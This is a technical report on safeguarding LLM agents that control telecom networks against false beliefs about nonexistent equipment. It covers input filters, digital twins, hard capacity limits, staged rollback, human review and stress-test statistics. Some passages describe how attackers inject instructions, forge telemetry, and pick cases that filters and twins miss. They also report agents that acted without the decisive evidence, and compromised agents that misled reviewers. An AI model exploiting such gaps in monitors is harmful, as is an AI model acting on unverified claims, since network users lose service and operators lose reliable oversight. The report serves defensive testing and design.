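Even an accurate record can't resolve an ambiguous name. If two sites have a "backup link", the software should ask which one the requester means, because picking the likelier match could shut down the wrong equipment. Approximate search is riskier still, because a search for the nonexistent cell NORTH-4 might return NORTH-3, giving the agent a real identifier for a cell the requester didn't mean. The software should accept only an exact match or an alias that the operator has approved. If it finds only similar names, it should ask whether the requester meant one of them.

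New elements cause the opposite problem, because an operator may create a slice for an event and use it within minutes, before the inventory has an entry. A strict check would reject this legitimate request, but accepting every unlisted slice would let invented ones through. It is better to set the maximum age of a record by the type of element. A router's record can reasonably be a day old, but for a slice the software should directly query the controller that creates slices. Deletions require the same query, since a slice that existed when the agent made its plan may be gone when the command goes out.

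Asking the controller helps only if the attacker has not already tampered with it, for example by forging telemetry. An inventory that copies its entries from the controller can't serve as a second source.

### What false rejections cost

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all the elements people mention are real. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 mentions of network elements and 10 of them refer to something that does not exist. A check catches 99% of the nonexistent elements and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the real ones. It then raises

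$$10 \times 0.99 + 9{,}990 \times 0.005 \approx 9.9 + 50 \approx 60$$

alarms, of which about 10 are right. An engineer who looks into an alarm will find a real element five times out of six.

To make half the alarms correct, the operator would have to reduce wrongful rejections to about 0.1%. That is hard with an incomplete inventory, because a real element missing from it can trigger an alarm each time somebody mentions it. Krentsel and colleagues make the same argument about controllers. They consider even a 1% false-alarm rate too high, which would mean about three false alarms a day at one check every five minutes.

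The problem grows with the size of a plan. If a plan relies on 20 real elements and the errors are independent, the chance that the check wrongly rejects at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The check would block almost one in ten good plans. This would slow repairs, and engineers might get used to overriding the check and so dismiss correct alarms more easily.

A second lookup can remove many false alarms before they reach anyone. If the software queries neighbouring equipment after each rejection, and this confirms 90% of the real elements that the first check rejected, the 50 false alarms fall to 5. The 10 correct alarms remain if the second lookup never confirms a nonexistent element, so two in three alarms are now correct. The branch office check should therefore go on to the router's list of ports when the inventory has no match.

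These figures assume that nonexistent elements appear through random mistakes. An attacker can send many tickets with invented names. A larger share of the alarms would then be correct, but engineers would have more of them to handle. An attacker can also look for cases the check is likely to miss. For example, a decommissioned cell that the inventory still lists as in service would pass the lookup, leaving only the live reading to reject it.

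## What limits the damage when that check fails?

Several safeguards can still limit the damage when the inventory is wrong or the check does not run. The most dependable is a hard limit based on what real devices report. In the earlier energy-saving example, cells A, B and C can each carry 100 units of traffic, and the agent plans to switch off B and C because it believes a fourth cell, D, is running. Suppose the inventory also wrongly lists D as in service, and a software fault skips the live reading. The plan then passes the check, and only the remaining safeguards can limit the damage.

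| Safeguard | Effect on the plan to switch off B and C | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs by meaning | None, because the entry for D is a description, not an instruction | One or more extra model calls |
| Trial on a digital twin | None, if the twin also contains D | Minutes |
| Hard limit on live capacity | Blocks the plan | Usually seconds |
| Narrow permissions | Confines the harm to cells the agent may control | Almost none |
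| Staged change with rollback | Shortens the overload | A waiting period after each stage |
| Human approval | Depends on whether the reviewer questions D | About half a minute, plus any queue |

### Filtering inputs by meaning

*PROMPTGUARD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, for a security workshop in February 2026) describes a filter for language models that divide radio capacity between network slices. The filter runs as an xApp and intercepts each prompt before it reaches the controlling model. A second language model separates the descriptions in the prompt, such as traffic figures, from the instructions, then estimates the probability that the instructions fall outside the operator's policy. If the probability reaches a threshold (0.7 in the test), the filter can delete the instructions and pass on the descriptions, isolate the source of the prompt, or hand control to a fixed allocation rule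 that uses no language model.

The test ran on an open-source radio testbed with GPT-4o. One high-priority user wanted 30 Mbps and another user wanted 10 Mbps. An even split gave the priority user 15 Mbps until the model began adjusting the shares. With PromptGuard, the priority user kept 25 Mbps when the attack began. Without a filter, that user's data rate did not recover properly. Two statistical filters, one that checked for unusual wording and one that checked for erratic output, did no better.

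This is good evidence of protection against injected instructions, but little evidence of protection against claims about nonexistent elements. Wang and colleagues include fabricated telemetry among their three kinds of attack but do not report results for each kind. A false description would probably get through, because $\alpha$ depends only on the instructions. For example, "Cell D has 100 units free" contains no instruction, so deleting the instructions would leave it in place, and the fixed allocation rule works from the same descriptions. AIOpsShield strips outsiders' text from logs, so it would remove such a claim if it arrived in that text, but not if it came from the inventory.

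Wang and colleagues report that PromptGuard meets the latency requirements of open radio networks but give no figure for the delay. The controller that hosts xApps runs control loops that last between 10 milliseconds and one second. In the test, the interval between decisions depended partly on the model's response time, so the network waited for the model. A loop of a few hundred milliseconds would probably leave little time to run a second model.

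### Trying the change on a copy of the network

A digital twin can reveal mistakes that no filter would catch, because it shows what a change would do. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom that tests changes this way. Language-model agents read the purpose of a change, work out which devices it affects and write a test plan. Conventional programs then compare the network before and after the change, checking, for example, whether traffic still reaches its destination or starts looping. A person gives the final approval.

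In eight test scenarios, Aether caught 94% of faulty changes and took 223 seconds on average. Its precision was 0.64, which means that 36% of the changes it blocked were fine. Each scenario had one faulty and one valid version, so the number of valid changes blocked for every faulty change tested was about

$$0.94 \times \frac{0.36}{0.64} \approx 0.53.$$

Aether therefore blocked about half of the valid changes. Many of these false alarms came from side tests that needed data the twin lacked. Precision rose to 0.89 when Auge and colleagues counted only the test aimed at the main problem.

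Aether's weakest result, and the most relevant one here, came from a router-maintenance scenario with a faulty backup path, where it caught only 60% of the bad changes. On a laboratory replica of an internet provider's network with 25 routers, Auge and colleagues recreated two past incidents, and Aether caught both every time. Those runs took 395 and 414 seconds on average, which is fast compared with manual testing but too slow for a control loop that has to react within a second.

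None of these tests used a false inventory. If the inventory lists D and the twin is built from it, the twin contains a working cell D. The simulation then counts D's capacity, as the agent did, and the plan passes. Comparing the network before and after the change does not help either, because D appears in both versions.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security operations centres. In one of its examples, a digital twin stops the agent from quarantining the only active DNS server (the machine that turns names into network addresses). If the twin also included a second DNS server that didn't exist, the quarantine would look harmless.

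How the operator collects the twin's data therefore matters more than how accurately the twin simulates traffic. Aether can read devices directly, and a nonexistent router would not answer. But in its production use cases, Aether collects data through the operator's existing orchestration software, so it doesn't have to contact every device. Whether a false entry survives then depends on how that software handles a device that never reports.

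The outage that Krentsel and colleagues traced to an incomplete topology shows the same weakness. The controller's solver had chosen the best routes for the data it received, so running more simulations on that data would have produced the same answer.

### Hard limits on what the agent may do

Software can treat everything the model produces as a proposal and apply fixed rules before anything reaches the network. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes this design. The model picks an action from a finite list. A conventional program then evaluates a function $\sigma$, which returns "allow" or "deny" based on the action, its parameters and the context. Because $\sigma$ is not a language model, persuasive wording cannot change its result. If $\sigma$ returns "allow", a trusted component issues the real command.

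But $\sigma$ can still give the wrong answer if its context includes the false inventory. A rule that asks "does enough capacity remain?" and adds up the inventory's figures will count D. The rule has to use measurements from the devices themselves. Let $K$ be the cells that would stay on and whose own equipment confirms that they are working, and let $c_i$ be the capacity of cell $i$. The software allows the change only if

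$$\sum_{i \in K} c_i \ge (1+m)L_{\max},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the highest traffic expected before the other cells could be back on, and $m$ is a safety margin.

With $L_{\max} = 180$ and a margin of 10%, the network must keep 198 units. Switching off B and C would leave A's 100, so the software blocks this. Switching off B alone would leave 200, so it allows that. D adds nothing to the sum because no equipment reports for it. The rule prevents the outage even though neither the agent nor the software has detected that D does not exist.

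The rule has to use the expected peak load. If it used the current load, it would accept the plan at night, when A alone can carry the traffic, and would not prevent the morning shortage. Past measurements are a safer basis for estimating the peak than a forecast from another agent, which may contain the same false belief.

An attacker who can forge D's live reports can defeat this limit, and a compromised real cell can exaggerate its own capacity. Both attacks would be harder if the limit counted only traffic that a cell has recently carried and that its neighbours' measurements support. Equipment that has not been compromised can also send wrong reports. Krentsel and colleagues describe a router bug that sent duplicate messages, some of which reported that a working port had received no packets. With a capacity minimum, such an error would block a good change, which is usually less harmful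 than allowing a bad one.

Each kind of harm needs its own limit. A capacity minimum does not stop an agent from isolating the real port that a nonexistent router supposedly uses. A cap on how many active users one command may disconnect would help. Neither limit, nor any other based on network measurements, protects an engineer from a wasted trip. The capacity minimum can also delay legitimate work, for example when a newly installed cell has not yet begun to report.

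### Permissions, stages and rollback

Narrow permissions limit how much of the network one false belief can affect. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, explains why monitoring cannot replace them. An rApp with more access than it needs looks normal to a monitoring system because everything it does is authorised. A misled agent looks normal for the same reason. If an energy-saving agent can control only one site, a false belief can cause an outage at that site but not across a city. The agent can still switch off B and C, because it needs that permission to do its job.

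Permissions add almost no delay once they are in place, but somebody has to define them. Riggio finds that the standards for open radio networks do not yet fully specify how finely operators can divide an rApp's permissions or what the system must record for audits.

Staged changes limit how long the harm can continue. The software applies a small part of the change, monitors the network for a set period, and continues only if service stays healthy. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a system in a large cloud provider's network. The system saves each device's configuration before a change, caps the number of devices that agents can affect at once, and automatically restores the old state if health measurements get worse.

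In the three-cell example, the software would switch off B first and see no problem, because A and C can carry 200 units. When it then switched off C, A would be overloaded and the software would turn C back on. If detection took 30 seconds and restarting the cell took two minutes, 80 units of traffic would go unserved for two and a half minutes. Without rollback, the overload would last until an engineer found the cause, which could take hours. At night neither shutdown would cause a problem, so monitoring would have to continue into the morning to catch the shortage.

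Rollback can also fail if an agent shuts down the only working link to an office, because the command to restore the link cannot reach the office's router. Many routers can recover from this by automatically returning to their old settings unless a confirmation arrives within a few minutes.

The source of the rollback plan also matters. *SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to attach a reversal script to every action, and lets it act alone only when the action is reversible. But if the agent believes in D, its script might rely on D too. Rolling back to a saved copy of the real configuration avoids that problem. Neither method can restore an emergency call that the network has already dropped.

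### Do reviewers notice a plausible false cause?

Human approval is often the last safeguard, and the evidence suggests it is weak unless reviewers see more than the proposed action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an office agent's actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

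| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped volunteers a good deal. Linking the facts together may have helped further, but that extra benefit could be due to chance. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, although everything on the screen was true. A false inventory would put a false fact on the screen, with a link to the official record.

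In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

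The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The AI also raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But these physicians had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, while an engineer who starts from an agent's diagnosis has no earlier opinion.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from a misleading agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them, and technical experts were often more susceptible. But people may take more care in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies of experts working on realistic tasks, which found little or no excessive trust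 in AI. Network engineers who would have to deal with any resulting outage might therefore do better than unpaid volunteers.

Reviewers may become less careful with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who reviewed code from AI agents and found that approval rates rose over time, by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, while scrutiny fell. Operators can measure this problem by slipping known-bad proposals into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

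The order of information on the screen probably matters too. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), engineers who used AI reports to investigate failed tests warned that a wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. They valued the evidence section because it pointed them to relevant logs before they accepted or rejected the proposed cause. For the plan to switch off B and C, the most useful line would be that the plan relies on D, from which no equipment has reported, because a reviewer who sees only "switch off two underused cells" has nothing to question.

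### MobiLLM: several layers in one design

*MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these safeguards in a system that responds to attacks on open radio networks. One agent examines an alert and the related network data. A second matches the threat to an entry in MITRE FiGHT, a public catalogue of attacks on mobile networks and their countermeasures. A third turns the countermeasure into a plan, but it can use only a small set of workflows that people wrote in advance. The model supplies the parameters, and fixed code runs the workflow. A person must approve a configuration change before it takes effect. If no workflow fits the threat, the system only gives advice.

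Wen and colleagues tested ten samples of five kinds of attack, with five runs each. The system ranked the correct catalogue entry in its top three 94% of the time and first 72% of the time. It called the right action in only 64% of cases.

In one failure, an attacker was tricking phones into revealing their permanent identity numbers, and the system proposed turning on integrity protection, which detects altered messages. The plan would have achieved nothing, because the attack takes place before this protection starts. But it sounded sensible and used permitted tools in a permitted way, so only a reviewer who knew the order of the connection steps would have seen the mistake.

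A false element could get through in the same way. Fixed workflows prevent the model from inventing a dangerous command, but they don't prevent it from choosing the wrong real cell as a parameter. In that case human approval would be the main barrier, because Wen and colleagues do not describe a limit based on live capacity. They leave defences against prompt injection to future work. They place the system outside the time-critical part of the network, so waiting for approval does not delay radio control, but an attack can continue during the wait.

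### Live control or advice only?

Supporters of live control can cite Malik, of Microsoft Azure Networking, who reports that agents already resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without people, in minutes instead of hours. They take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions has visibly affected customers. An agent starts by giving advice and gains authority only after a sustained record of success. If its failure rate rises, the system automatically reduces that authority.

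Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, argue that older automation cannot handle unfamiliar faults and only raises an alarm for a person. To answer the objection about speed, they propose that large models set policy over periods longer than a second, small models adjust settings within a second, and existing programs continue to make the millisecond decisions. To answer the objection about hallucination, they propose formal rules and digital twins.

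The current evidence is a strong argument for confining agents to advice, at least for now. Bilal and colleagues find good support for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations or run a control loop. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), staff at security operations centres ranked overreliance above hallucination as a concern, and only a minority would trust a language model to decide alone. Even Gajjar and Shah concede that agents will remain too vulnerable for real deployment without provable limits and better safeguards.

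Malik's results are impressive, but they do not show whether the system would limit the damage from a deliberate attack. An agent can earn its authority by handling ordinary faults for months without encountering a reference to a nonexistent element, so its record is little evidence of how it would respond to one. The system automatically reduces an agent's authority only after something has gone wrong. Its redundancy check would catch a false backup only if it measured the backup directly, and Malik does not specify where the check gets its data.

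Limiting an agent to advice relies on human reviewers, who may approve a well-documented plan based on a false belief. It is also impractical for network decisions that are needed in under a second. A person can approve the policy behind those decisions, but not each one.

Whether an agent may act alone should depend on whether the operator can limit the harm using a measurement independent of the agent's beliefs. An agent could reasonably manage energy saving alone if the software enforces a minimum of live capacity and can wake cells quickly. An engineer should decide whether to shut down a site's last confirmed link, because the harm is immediate and losing the link may remove the means of restoring it. The engineer should get a fresh reading from the backup before approving the shutdown.

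## How can an agent be tested for false beliefs before it is deployed?

An operator can run a hallucination stress test by putting the agent on an emulated network, where the operator controls exactly what exists, and giving it reports about elements that don't exist. Nobody appears to have published such a test for network agents, but the most similar test, FaulT-Bench, and existing emulators provide much of what an operator would need.

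### The same ticket on two networks

In the earlier branch office example, with one router and two links, the tester builds two copies of the network and adds a working backup link to only one. In both copies, the agent receives the same ticket, which reports that link 1 is dropping packets and asks the agent to shut it down and let the backup take over. The agent should do this where the backup exists and refuse where it doesn't. An agent that always believes tickets or always doubts them will therefore fail in one of the copies.

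Other kinds of nonexistent element can have a matching real case too.

| Case type | What the ticket mentions | Matching real case | Right response to the nonexistent element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented element | A router that never existed, with a name that fits the operator's pattern | The same name, on a network that has the router | Report that no such router is on record |
| Decommissioned element | A router that the tester has removed but the inventory still lists | The same router, still running | Notice that no live reading supports the entry |
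| Near-miss name | A name one character away from a real router's | The router's correct name | Ask which router the writer means |
| Nonexistent link | A direct link between two real routers that have none | The same routers, with the link | Reject any plan that relies on the link |

The test should also include a few real elements that the inventory does not list yet. Without them, an agent could pass by trusting the inventory completely.

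Every test case must be solvable. If the tester forges the inventory, the telemetry and the controller's map so that they all agree, no agent can discover the truth, so the agent must have access to at least one accurate source. For *CTBench*, a set of telecom troubleshooting tasks, Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026) had independent experts attempt each task without seeing the answer. They kept 234 of 359 candidate tasks, 154 of them only after changes. A stress test would probably need similar checking.

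### Where to run the test

Three published environments cover parts of this testing. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia et al., 2025) describes NIKA, from which FaulT-Bench took its tools. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan et al., 2025) generates new tasks automatically. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda et al., 2026) tests mobile-network troubleshooting in English and Arabic.

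| Environment | Tasks | What it measures | Nonexistent elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIKA | 640 incidents on emulated networks, covering 54 kinds of problem | Whether the agent detects a fault, locates it and finds its cause | None in its list of incidents |
| NetArena | Unlimited tasks in data-centre planning, routing repair and cloud-service policy | Correctness, safety and speed | None as test cases, although an agent invented some itself |
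| TelcoAgent-Bench | About 1,470 dialogues on 15 kinds of problem | Recognition of the problem, order of tool calls, final summary, consistency | None described |

NIKA is the best starting point for routers and links. It runs real networking software, offers more than 30 tools, and records the network's true state each time the agent calls one. A tester could therefore check whether an element existed when the agent relied on it. In the published results, GPT-5 detected 89% of problems, located 68.7% and found the cause of 55.3%. NIKA's incidents include forged DNS answers and hijacked routes, which are a kind of false information, but the affected devices are real. A tester would have to add tickets, healthy networks and an inventory, as well as a way to score changes, since NIKA does not yet score repairs.

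NetArena already checks whether each step of a repair breaks anything, so it could catch an agent that briefly cuts off an office and then restores it. The mistakes Zhou and colleagues observed included invented attributes of network nodes, which made commands fail visibly. The tested agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, so their low scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. NetArena's task generator is more useful, because it could produce new false names for every test and prevent developers from training an agent on the answers.

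TelcoAgent-Bench covers cells and slices, which NIKA's networks lack, but it does not model how an agent interprets its tools' output and then reconsiders. Adding an invented cell to the benchmark would reveal little, because an agent needs to see an empty lookup to learn that the cell is missing. To test for false beliefs about cells, a tester would do better to connect the agent to a simulated radio network, as Aizikovich and colleagues did with their traffic-steering application.

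The test network also needs something the agent can damage. In *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), agents configure a network that already carries many services for other customers, because a careless change on an almost empty network harms nobody. None of the agents in the pilot damaged those services, which Bracciale and colleagues attribute to the network's strict separation of customers. A well-protected test network can therefore make a careless agent look safe. In the branch office, link 2 should be busy enough that losing link 1 causes a measurable overload.

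The test tools also need checking. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found tools in agent-testing environments that report success without making the change they claim. At least five of the 25 tools in AgentDojo, a widely used security test, did not behave as described. In a stress test, a simulated controller that returns "success" for any command would reinforce the agent's false belief that the backup link exists. Before each run, the tester should query the missing element through every tool and check that the responses match a real network's.

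### Changing the wording and the channel

A stress test should vary the wording while keeping the network unchanged, as FaulT-Bench does. A confident claim, a hesitant one and a passing mention would be enough. The tester could deliver each through a ticket, a log, a retrieved document, the agent's memory and a message from another agent.

The tester would start with a confidently worded ticket and change either the wording or the channel, but never both. That gives seven versions of each case type. Four case types, each with matching real cases, would then need 56 conditions, compared with 120 for testing every combination. The smaller design shows which factor matters but misses effects that depend on a particular combination, such as a passing mention that works only in a log.

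With ten elements per condition, the smaller design would take 56 hours on one machine and cost about $220, and the full design would take 120 hours and cost about $460. These estimates are based on the runs by Tseng and colleagues, which averaged about six minutes and 39 cents each. Writing and checking the cases would probably cost far more than running them.

### Four measures

Let $N$ be the number of runs with a nonexistent element and $R$ the number with its real match. The main results are

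$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{n_{\text{accept}}}{N}, \qquad \text{action} = \frac{n_{\text{act}}}{N},$$

$$\text{false rejection} = \frac{r_{\text{reject}}}{R}, \qquad \text{no answer} = \frac{n_{\text{none}} + r_{\text{none}}}{N + R}.$$

Here $n_{\text{accept}}$ counts the runs in which the agent treats the nonexistent element as real, and $n_{\text{act}}$ counts those in which it recommends or issues a command that relies on the element. For real elements, $r_{\text{reject}}$ counts the runs in which the agent wrongly rejects the element. This count should also include runs in which the agent asks needless questions about a clearly named element, because otherwise an agent could score perfectly by asking about everything. Even a low false-rejection rate matters, because nearly all the elements in ordinary tickets are real. The counts $n_{\text{none}}$ and $r_{\text{none}}$ cover the runs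 of each kind that end without an answer.

Testers have to report the no-answer rate alongside the other rates, with separate figures for nonexistent and real elements. Otherwise an agent that often gives up, as Claude Code did on the vaguest FaulT-Bench tickets, would look safer than it is.

To count actions, the tester should decide in advance which command would do the damage, here "shut down link 1", and compare how often the agent issues it when tickets do and don't mention the nonexistent backup. If the agent shuts down link 1 in 30% of runs with the mention and 4% without it, the mention accounts for about 26 percentage points and ordinary bad judgement for the other 4.

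### Why belief and action need separate scores

An agent can write that it has not confirmed the backup exists, then shut down link 1 anyway. Another agent can believe the backup exists but lack permission to change anything. A single score would hide this difference, and the two agents need different remedies.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with acting in 656 cases from fields such as customer service, healthcare and infrastructure. In some cases the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead, while in others it must investigate with tools and then act. Three agents faced the same set of cases in both forms. They judged at least 95% correctly, but completed at most 52% correctly when they had to investigate and act. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because acting offers more ways to fail. Still, asking an agent which network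 links exist would be a poor substitute for watching what it does.

When no action is justified, an agent passes this test only if it collects the evidence that rules the action out and then refrains. An agent that left link 1 running without looking anything up would not get credit, even though its choice was correct. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of the cases where no action was justified. The scoring program also counts each piece of evidence only toward the thing it describes, so a healthy reading from link 2 would not count as evidence for the backup.

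In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three agents still acted in 23, 20 and 23 of them. When the person making the request claimed to have already checked the missing record, those numbers fell to 6, 10 and 6. Testers therefore can't assume that the most reassuring request is the one most likely to make an agent act without the record.

An agent can also answer correctly without running the checks that would support its answer. In CTBench, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, reconstructed 88% of traffic paths correctly but ran only 56% of the checks that experts had listed. Another, which used Sonnet 5.5, scored 98% for finding the two ends of each path but ran only 15% of the checks. Yan and colleagues accept only one set of commands per task, so the agents may have gathered some valid evidence that earned no credit. An agent that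 guesses well on real paths could still fail when asked about a path that doesn't exist.

### When a language model is the judge

A free-text diagnosis is easiest to grade with another language model, but the judge can make the same mistake as the agent. Unless it has the true list of elements, it may accept the backup link as real. It may also give credit for a well-organised explanation, or follow instructions planted in the agent's log. Tseng and colleagues list their use of a model as judge among the limitations of FaulT-Bench.

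Automatic text comparison is no safer. Bariah and colleagues measured how closely each agent's final summary resembled a reference summary. In English, all eight models scored between 0.82 and 0.89 out of 1. Yet the best model followed the reference sequence of tool calls exactly in only 30% of cases, and one that never followed it exactly still scored 0.85 for its summaries. "The backup link is carrying traffic" and "the backup link is not carrying traffic" differ by one word, so a similarity score could easily miss that they contradict each other.

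A judge's errors are especially damaging when failures are rare. If a judge were wrong 12% of the time in both directions, about as often as the one in AbstentionBench, and the agent's true acceptance rate were 1%, the measured rate would be

$$0.01 \times 0.88 + 0.99 \times 0.12 \approx 12.8\%.$$

Almost all the reported failures would be the judge's own.

A program can score the agent's actions without a judge by comparing its commands and the network's final state with the truth. Lin and colleagues score all their cases by fixed rules. To make beliefs scorable too, the agent could fill in a form listing every element its plan relies on, and a program could compare the form with the emulator's list. The agent should fill in the form after it has committed to a decision, because asking it directly whether the backup exists might prompt a check it would otherwise have skipped. People should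 still read a sample of the diagnoses to look for beliefs that the form missed.

### How many runs are enough?

Zhou and colleagues give each success rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ runs a 95% confidence interval of

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For a rate near 50%, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either way with 100 runs, and 1.4 with 5,000. In their own comparison, larger sets of tasks clearly separated several agents that small sets left indistinguishable. But the formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because the interval then has zero width, which would mean that even ten clean runs prove the agent never fails.

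A better method for that case asks how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To get below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, which would occupy one machine for 300 hours at FaulT-Bench's speed. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

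Bracciale and colleagues recommend using the rule to decide how many runs to make. Their pilot also shows that a small sample without damage is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In its largest experiment, none of the 20 runs for each type of interface damaged another customer's service. By the exact formula, that result is compatible with a damage rate of up to 14% for each type.

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same cases can take fewer runs. In another part of the pilot, agents with a raw command line failed on all six test cases, while agents that submitted structured service requests succeeded on all six. If the interface made no difference, a result this one-sided would have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. An operator could compare an agent with and without state grounding in the same way.

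The 1% limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. If the tester runs ten cases 30 times each, the 300 runs give a good estimate for those ten cases but very little information about others. Using 300 different elements is better. Even then, a test that uses only tickets gives no upper limit on the rate of failures caused by logs or poisoned memory.

### An attacker chooses the cases

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

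$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The chance of at least one success passes 50% after 69 attempts. Real attempts might not be independent, and an operator may notice a run of tickets about missing equipment and block the sender. But an attacker who finds a case that works can reuse it.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and all ten failures come from the 50 runs in which a log mentions a nonexistent link in passing. The average failure rate is 1%, but the rate for that kind of case is 20%, and an attacker would use only that kind. In general, if a kind of case makes up a share $w$ of the test and the average failure rate is $\bar{p}$, the failure rate for that kind can be as high as $\bar{p}/w$. The average sets no limit on the failure rate for a kind of case that the test leaves out.

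An average score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how the agent will handle honest mistakes, if the test resembles the operator's real tickets. But an attacker who knows which cases work best will succeed at least as often as the average, and may succeed every time.

Operators should therefore report the worst result for any combination of case type and channel, and test each combination enough times to support that result. Four types and five channels make 20 combinations. At 300 runs each, testing the nonexistent elements alone would take 6,000 runs, which would require 600 hours on one machine and cost about $2,300. Several machines could finish in a few days.

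Testers can also search for weaknesses as an attacker would. Zhou and colleagues propose using an agent's earlier failures to generate harder cases, and testers could use the same method to find the names and wordings that an agent accepts most readily. Failures from such a search belong in a separate report, because including cases chosen to make the agent fail would distort the estimate for ordinary use. Finding no failures is encouraging, but a more patient attacker might still succeed. Zhou and colleagues also caution that success in an emulator does not show that an agent is ready for a live network, which has missing data and hidden dependencies.

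### What the industry plans to ask for

In October 2026, TM Forum announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with Accenture and ten founding operators, according to TelecomTV. The certification defines levels of trust, and operators are expected to produce evidence that their policies, people, processes and technical controls work. Guy Lupo of TM Forum wants an operator to be able to reconstruct any decision, including which agent acted, what instructions it had, what it changed and whether it stayed within its permissions. He warns that logs alone may not be enough to do this.

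Such records would help an operator trace a false belief after an outage, but not measure beforehand how often an agent accepts nonexistent elements. An agent with complete records could still shut down link 1. TelecomTV's account of the scheme mentions monitoring of model performance and thresholds for acceptable behaviour, but no test for false beliefs.

At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas in October, more than 200 developers in 40 teams built safeguards for autonomous agents and tried them in a simulated telecom environment. The winning team, from Infosys, stopped operations that exceeded set limits and passed the decision to a person. Such a trial tests whether a safeguard responds to a breach, but shutting down a link may not breach any limit until the traffic has nowhere to go.

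Terje Jensen, a security officer at Telenor, told TelecomTV that the company asks its suppliers whether they use the most advanced AI models to look for vulnerabilities, and wants to know about any they find without waiting for a patch. Jensen also values these models as testers because they try scenarios that a person would dismiss as too unlikely. Those scenarios could include a router that does not exist.

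Bilal and colleagues propose something more specific, an "operational assurance contract". For each level of authority, it would specify the permitted tools, compulsory checks and required evidence, as well as the arrangements for rollout, rollback and audit. They distinguish this from an "agent card", which can document the obligations but does not enforce them. The contract could also require a minimum result in a stress test before an agent is allowed to shut down links.

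Formal standards are further away. *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) describes work on AI agents at several standards bodies, including 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. None of these bodies has yet defined a common architecture for agents. 3GPP is still studying 6G in its Release 20, and binding specifications begin with Release 21. Until there is a common architecture, an operator can put its own requirements in a purchase contract. It could ask the supplier to report the four measures by case type and channel, with the number of runs used for each. The operator could then repeat the test with names that the supplier has never seen.
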